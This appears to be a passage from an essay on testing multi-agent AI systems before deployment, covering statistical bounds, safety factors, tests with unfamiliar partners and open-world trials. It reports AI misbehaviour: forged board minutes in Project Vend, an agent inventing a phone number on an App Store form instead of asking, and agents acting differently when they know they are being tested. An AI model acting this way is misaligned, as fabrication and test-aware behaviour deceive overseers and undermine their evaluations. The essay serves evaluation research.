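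The simulation and the sandbox can both end well for different reasons, and that is also a discrepancy. Suppose the budget survived the simulation because voters removed greedy treasurers, but survived the sandbox because the payment software rejected large orders. The company no longer has evidence that elections protect the budget. It should find out why the voters stopped removing greedy treasurers before it gives the agents access to real credits.

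Reid and colleagues warn that the extra human involvement in a pilot may hide coordination problems that appear when people step back. In Project Vend, for example, a human buyer kept the $5 MacBook deal from costing anything. The company should log every human intervention in its pilot and count a month as a failure of the agents if it went well only because a person stepped in.

### What a clean record is worth

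Say that none of the runs in a stage ended in collapse. How high could the true collapse rate still be? If each run collapses with probability *q*, the chance that *n* independent runs all survive is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the largest *q* for which this chance is still at least 5 per cent. Setting (1 − *q*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *q* gives

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Runs without a collapse | Upper bound on the collapse rate |
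|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | about 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

*The 95 per cent upper bound after a clean record.*

GPT-4o's groups survived all five runs under a king in SovSim, but their collapse rate could still be as high as 45 per cent. Emergence AI published a single run of the Claude town, in which nobody died, and one such run rules out only death rates above 95 per cent. In a set of thirty runs, the upper bound on the collapse rate is about 10 per cent if none collapse and about 15 per cent if one does.

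The claim about elected leaders is a comparison, so testing it also requires runs without a leader. Suppose all five groups with a leader survive and two of the five without one do. A difference this large could still arise by chance. If leaders made no difference and seven of the ten groups were going to survive anyway, all five groups with a leader would be among them about 8 per cent of the time.

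The bound applies only when the model, prompts, rules and resource are the same as in the sandbox. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, law-making hardly helped under fatal scarcity, and no number of extra runs under abundance would have revealed this. The runs must also be independent, so rounds within one run do not count as separate runs.

Repetition is a slow way to find rare failures, because bringing the upper bound on the failure rate down to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. Reid and colleagues recommend deliberately causing trouble instead, for instance by planting a malfunctioning agent or cutting off communication. Faulkner and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they gave their fishery a permanent competitive leader.

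Such a test shows what a bad treasurer would do but not how often the agents would elect one. If they elected one in 2 per cent of monthly elections, and a bad treasurer always emptied the budget, the chance of a collapse within a year would be 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22 per cent. The company would still have to find the actual rate, which depends on who stands for election.

### Multiplying by a safety factor

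To allow for the gap between simulation and reality, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate *p* observed in simulation by a *safety factor*, here called *k*:

estimated deployment rate = *p* × *k*

If 2 per cent of simulated runs fail and the factor is 5, the estimated failure rate in deployment is 10 per cent. They recommend a smaller factor for a well-validated simulation of a constrained environment and a larger one for a model of a complex real setting, but they don't suggest values.

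The formula fails when the observed failure rate, *p*, is zero or too high. If no run failed, the estimate is zero, whatever the factor and however few the runs. The company can instead multiply the upper bound on the failure rate, so that thirty runs without a failure and a factor of 5 give about 48 per cent. If 30 per cent of runs failed, a factor of 5 gives an impossible 150 per cent. The company can avoid this by applying the factor to the odds. A rate of 30 per cent means odds of 3 to 7, and five times that is 15 to 7, or 68 per cent.

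The factor itself is much harder to justify. Measuring it would require the failure rates of many groups of agents both in simulation and in deployment. The vending business comes closest to providing one such pair of rates, but that comparison was not controlled. A factor also cannot account for a failure that the simulation makes impossible, such as the forged board minutes in Project Vend.

The factor may be more useful for planning how much to test. A company that can tolerate a failure rate of 10 per cent and assumes a factor of 5 needs to show that the simulated rate is below 2 per cent. That takes about 150 runs without a failure, whereas several of the sandbox studies ran only five under each condition. The factor of 5 is a guess, but stating it openly lets others challenge it.

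### Unfamiliar partners

Agents may do well in a sandbox only because they suit each other. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents a test for this problem in agents that learn by trial and error. The test separates the *substrate*, the game world with its map and physical rules, from the *background population*, a set of agents that the tested agents have never met. Agents may train in the substrate without limit. The test then puts them in the same substrate with the background population, in one of more than 80 scenarios.

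The tested agents outnumber the strangers in *resident* mode and are outnumbered in *visitor* mode. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car manufacturer, for which both modes matter because it can't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. For the company with the elected treasurer, a resident test would replace two of the ten agents with agents from another firm. A visitor test would put its treasurer in charge of nine strangers. A treasurer whose authority depends on habits the ten agents developed together might pass the resident test and fail the visitor test.

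Some weaknesses that appeared with unfamiliar partners were not visible in training scores. Agents trained to maximise the group's total reward often coped worse with unfamiliar partners than agents trained to maximise their own reward. Perhaps the agents trained on group reward had learned to rely on their partners to cooperate.

The greedy newcomer that Piatti and colleagues added to their fishery came close to a resident test, but it ran on the same model as the others and differed only in its instructions. Leibo and colleagues also have a mode that fills every seat with copies of one agent, to see what would happen if everyone behaved alike. The fisheries with a single model resemble this mode, so their results apply only to groups of copies and don't show how agents would behave with strangers.

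*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) keeps the assumption that agents already know the substrate, to isolate the effect of new partners. An agent can therefore pass and still fail under a new voting rule. A 2024 contest for language-model agents, described in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025), changed the situations as well. Contestants wrote the code around a language model and practised on public scenarios, such as haggling and a labour dispute. The organisers then judged the agents on scenarios the contestants had not seen.

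Some agents had moderate success in negotiation, but they struggled when they had to persuade others or enforce norms. That is discouraging for an elected leader who has no power to punish and must rely on persuasion. However, the contest used models from 2024, and newer ones may do better. It also included only scenarios in which the agents could gain by cooperating, so it is a weak test of whether a treasurer knows when to refuse.

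### New wording and new rules

A company can also vary the prompts and the rules. Reid and colleagues suggest rewording the agents' prompts without changing their intent and checking whether the group's behavior changes. They point out that an agent with a reworded prompt or one new tool is in effect a different agent. If the budget collapses under one wording but not another, the original result depended on the wording.

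Testing every combination takes many runs. Three voting rules, four wordings and two levels of scarcity make 24 combinations, and 30 runs of each make 720, more than the 640 that Faulkner and colleagues ran in their main experiment. Drawing a combination at random for each run requires far fewer. Thirty runs without a collapse would put an upper bound of about 10 per cent on the average collapse rate across all the combinations. But if one of the 24 combinations always led to collapse, thirty random draws would have a 28 per cent chance of missing it. The company should therefore add a few runs of any combination it has reason to think is risky, such as severe scarcity with a rule that lets a candidate win on a small share of the vote.

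### Predictions before the pilot

Once a pilot has ended, almost any failure can look like something the sandbox predicted. The simulated shopkeeper's report to the FBI resembles Claudius's attempt to email Anthropic's security team, but nobody had said beforehand how close a match had to be to count.

A company can avoid this problem by writing down numerical predictions before the pilot starts. It might predict that the budget will last all six months, that the treasurer will refuse at least one proposal in ten, and that voters will remove any treasurer who takes more than a fifth of the credits. It should also ask someone who knows the business but has not seen the sandbox results to predict the same things independently. If that person's predictions are just as accurate, the sandbox did not improve the company's predictions, even if it looked realistic.

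The company can then use the pilot's logs to improve the sandbox. It could adjust the simulated proposals until they match the first three months of real ones in size, timing and honesty, then check whether the sandbox predicts the next three months. If it used all six months for the adjustment, a good match would prove little. Reid and colleagues caution that detailed simulations are especially hard to calibrate. Added detail can make a simulation look more realistic in general but harder to fit to any particular system.

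Logs also record only what agents did under the rules in force. If the department had an appointed treasurer during the pilot, its logs cannot show how the agents would have voted for one. Anyone who uses a language model to search the logs for secret deals or ignored orders should check a sample of its judgements against those of human readers, and repeat the check whenever the agents or the model changes.

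### One long trial in the real world

Some questions need a test outside the sandbox. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) use the term *open-world evaluation* for a long, messy, realistic task that researchers run once or a few times and study closely. Such a task typically involves live users or services and would take a person days or weeks. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability under test, and the researchers read the logs rather than rely on a score. None of these features is essential, and Kapoor and colleagues count Project Vend as an example.

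For their own first trial, they asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The trial cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had replied. People intervened five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a software crash. The fifth was avoidable, since the agent had lost track of login details it had already received.

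When Apple's form required a phone number, the agent made one up instead of asking. Apple approved the app anyway, so its approval, like a treasurer's, is weak evidence that anyone checked the details. The researchers noticed the invented number only when they reviewed the logs. They had told the agent that they would judge it partly on how much avoidable help it needed, which may have encouraged it to invent the number.

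Kapoor and colleagues also told the agent it was being tested. They argue that this matters little for tests of whether an agent can do something, because success demonstrates the ability either way. They accept that it matters more for tests of how an agent chooses to behave. An agent acting as treasurer may refuse a bribe it would otherwise take if it knows about the test, so telling the agent about an open-world test of authority would weaken the result.

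A single collapse under an elected leader is enough to refute the claim that such leaders prevent collapse. A single trial without a collapse is much less informative, because it leaves the upper bound on the collapse rate at 95 per cent. Kapoor and colleagues likewise regard open-world evaluations as early warnings of what agents can do, but as poor guides to how reliably they do it or which model is better.

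They recommend that researchers state exactly what they are measuring, record every human intervention, publish the logs, watch the agent in real time, rehearse first and report the cost. Almost every earlier trial they surveyed omitted at least one important item of this kind. Their app trial used one main agent, so it did not test authority between agents, but they plan later trials on AI governance.

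### Money for better testbeds

Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a funding call of up to $10 million on 11 June 2026. The partners are Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, with support from Google.org. Testbeds are one of four priorities, alongside the science of agent networks, the infrastructure that agents use to deal with each other, and human oversight. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds* sets five requirements for a testbed:

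- *Scalable:* it can hold a realistic number of agents with a suitable variety of tools and knowledge.
- *High-fidelity:* its agents behave like the most advanced ones, not like rough abstractions.
- *Externally valid:* researchers can state the deployment conditions under which its results deserve trust, and those under which they don't.
- *Safe and secure:* researchers can study dangerous group behaviour without releasing it.
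- *Reproducible:* different teams can compare their methods on it.

The wording on external validity sensibly requires a testbed's builders to say where the results stop applying, rather than to make it resemble every deployment, which would be hopeless. Few of the sandbox studies have stated the limits of their results with any precision.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, also addresses a gap in the Gradient Institute's guidance. The guidance assumes that one organisation controls all the agents and can halt the move from one stage to the next, whereas the call gives priority to agents that belong to different parties. Researchers could apply for up to $300,000, or for between $300,000 and $1 million, for projects of one or two years. Applications closed on 8 August 2026, with decisions due in the autumn. As of October, the foundation's blog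 had announced the call's launch but no awards.

Even $1 million would not buy everything on the list, because money spent on scale cannot be spent on fidelity. Every agent runs on a model, and better models usually cost more. Suppose an advanced agent costs $100 for a simulated month. A group of ten then costs $1,000, and $30,000 pays for thirty runs, enough to put an upper bound of about 10 per cent on the failure rate if none fails. A single run with a thousand such agents would cost $100,000. It would cost even more if the agents read one another's messages, because each would have far more to read.

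With a model that costs a hundredth as much, the same $30,000 would pay for thirty runs with a thousand agents, but the results would be about the cheaper model. The Cooperative AI Foundation suggests *distilled* models, smaller ones trained to imitate a larger one, as possible stand-ins. Researchers would have to check in particular whether the stand-in handles authority as the larger model does, since in SovSim GPT-4o was a far more restrained king than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. A team could run the large model and its stand-in side by side in groups of ten and compare who gains power and how often the budget collapses. If the results matched, the team would have some reason to use the stand-in for a thousand agents, though this check would miss differences that appear only in large groups.
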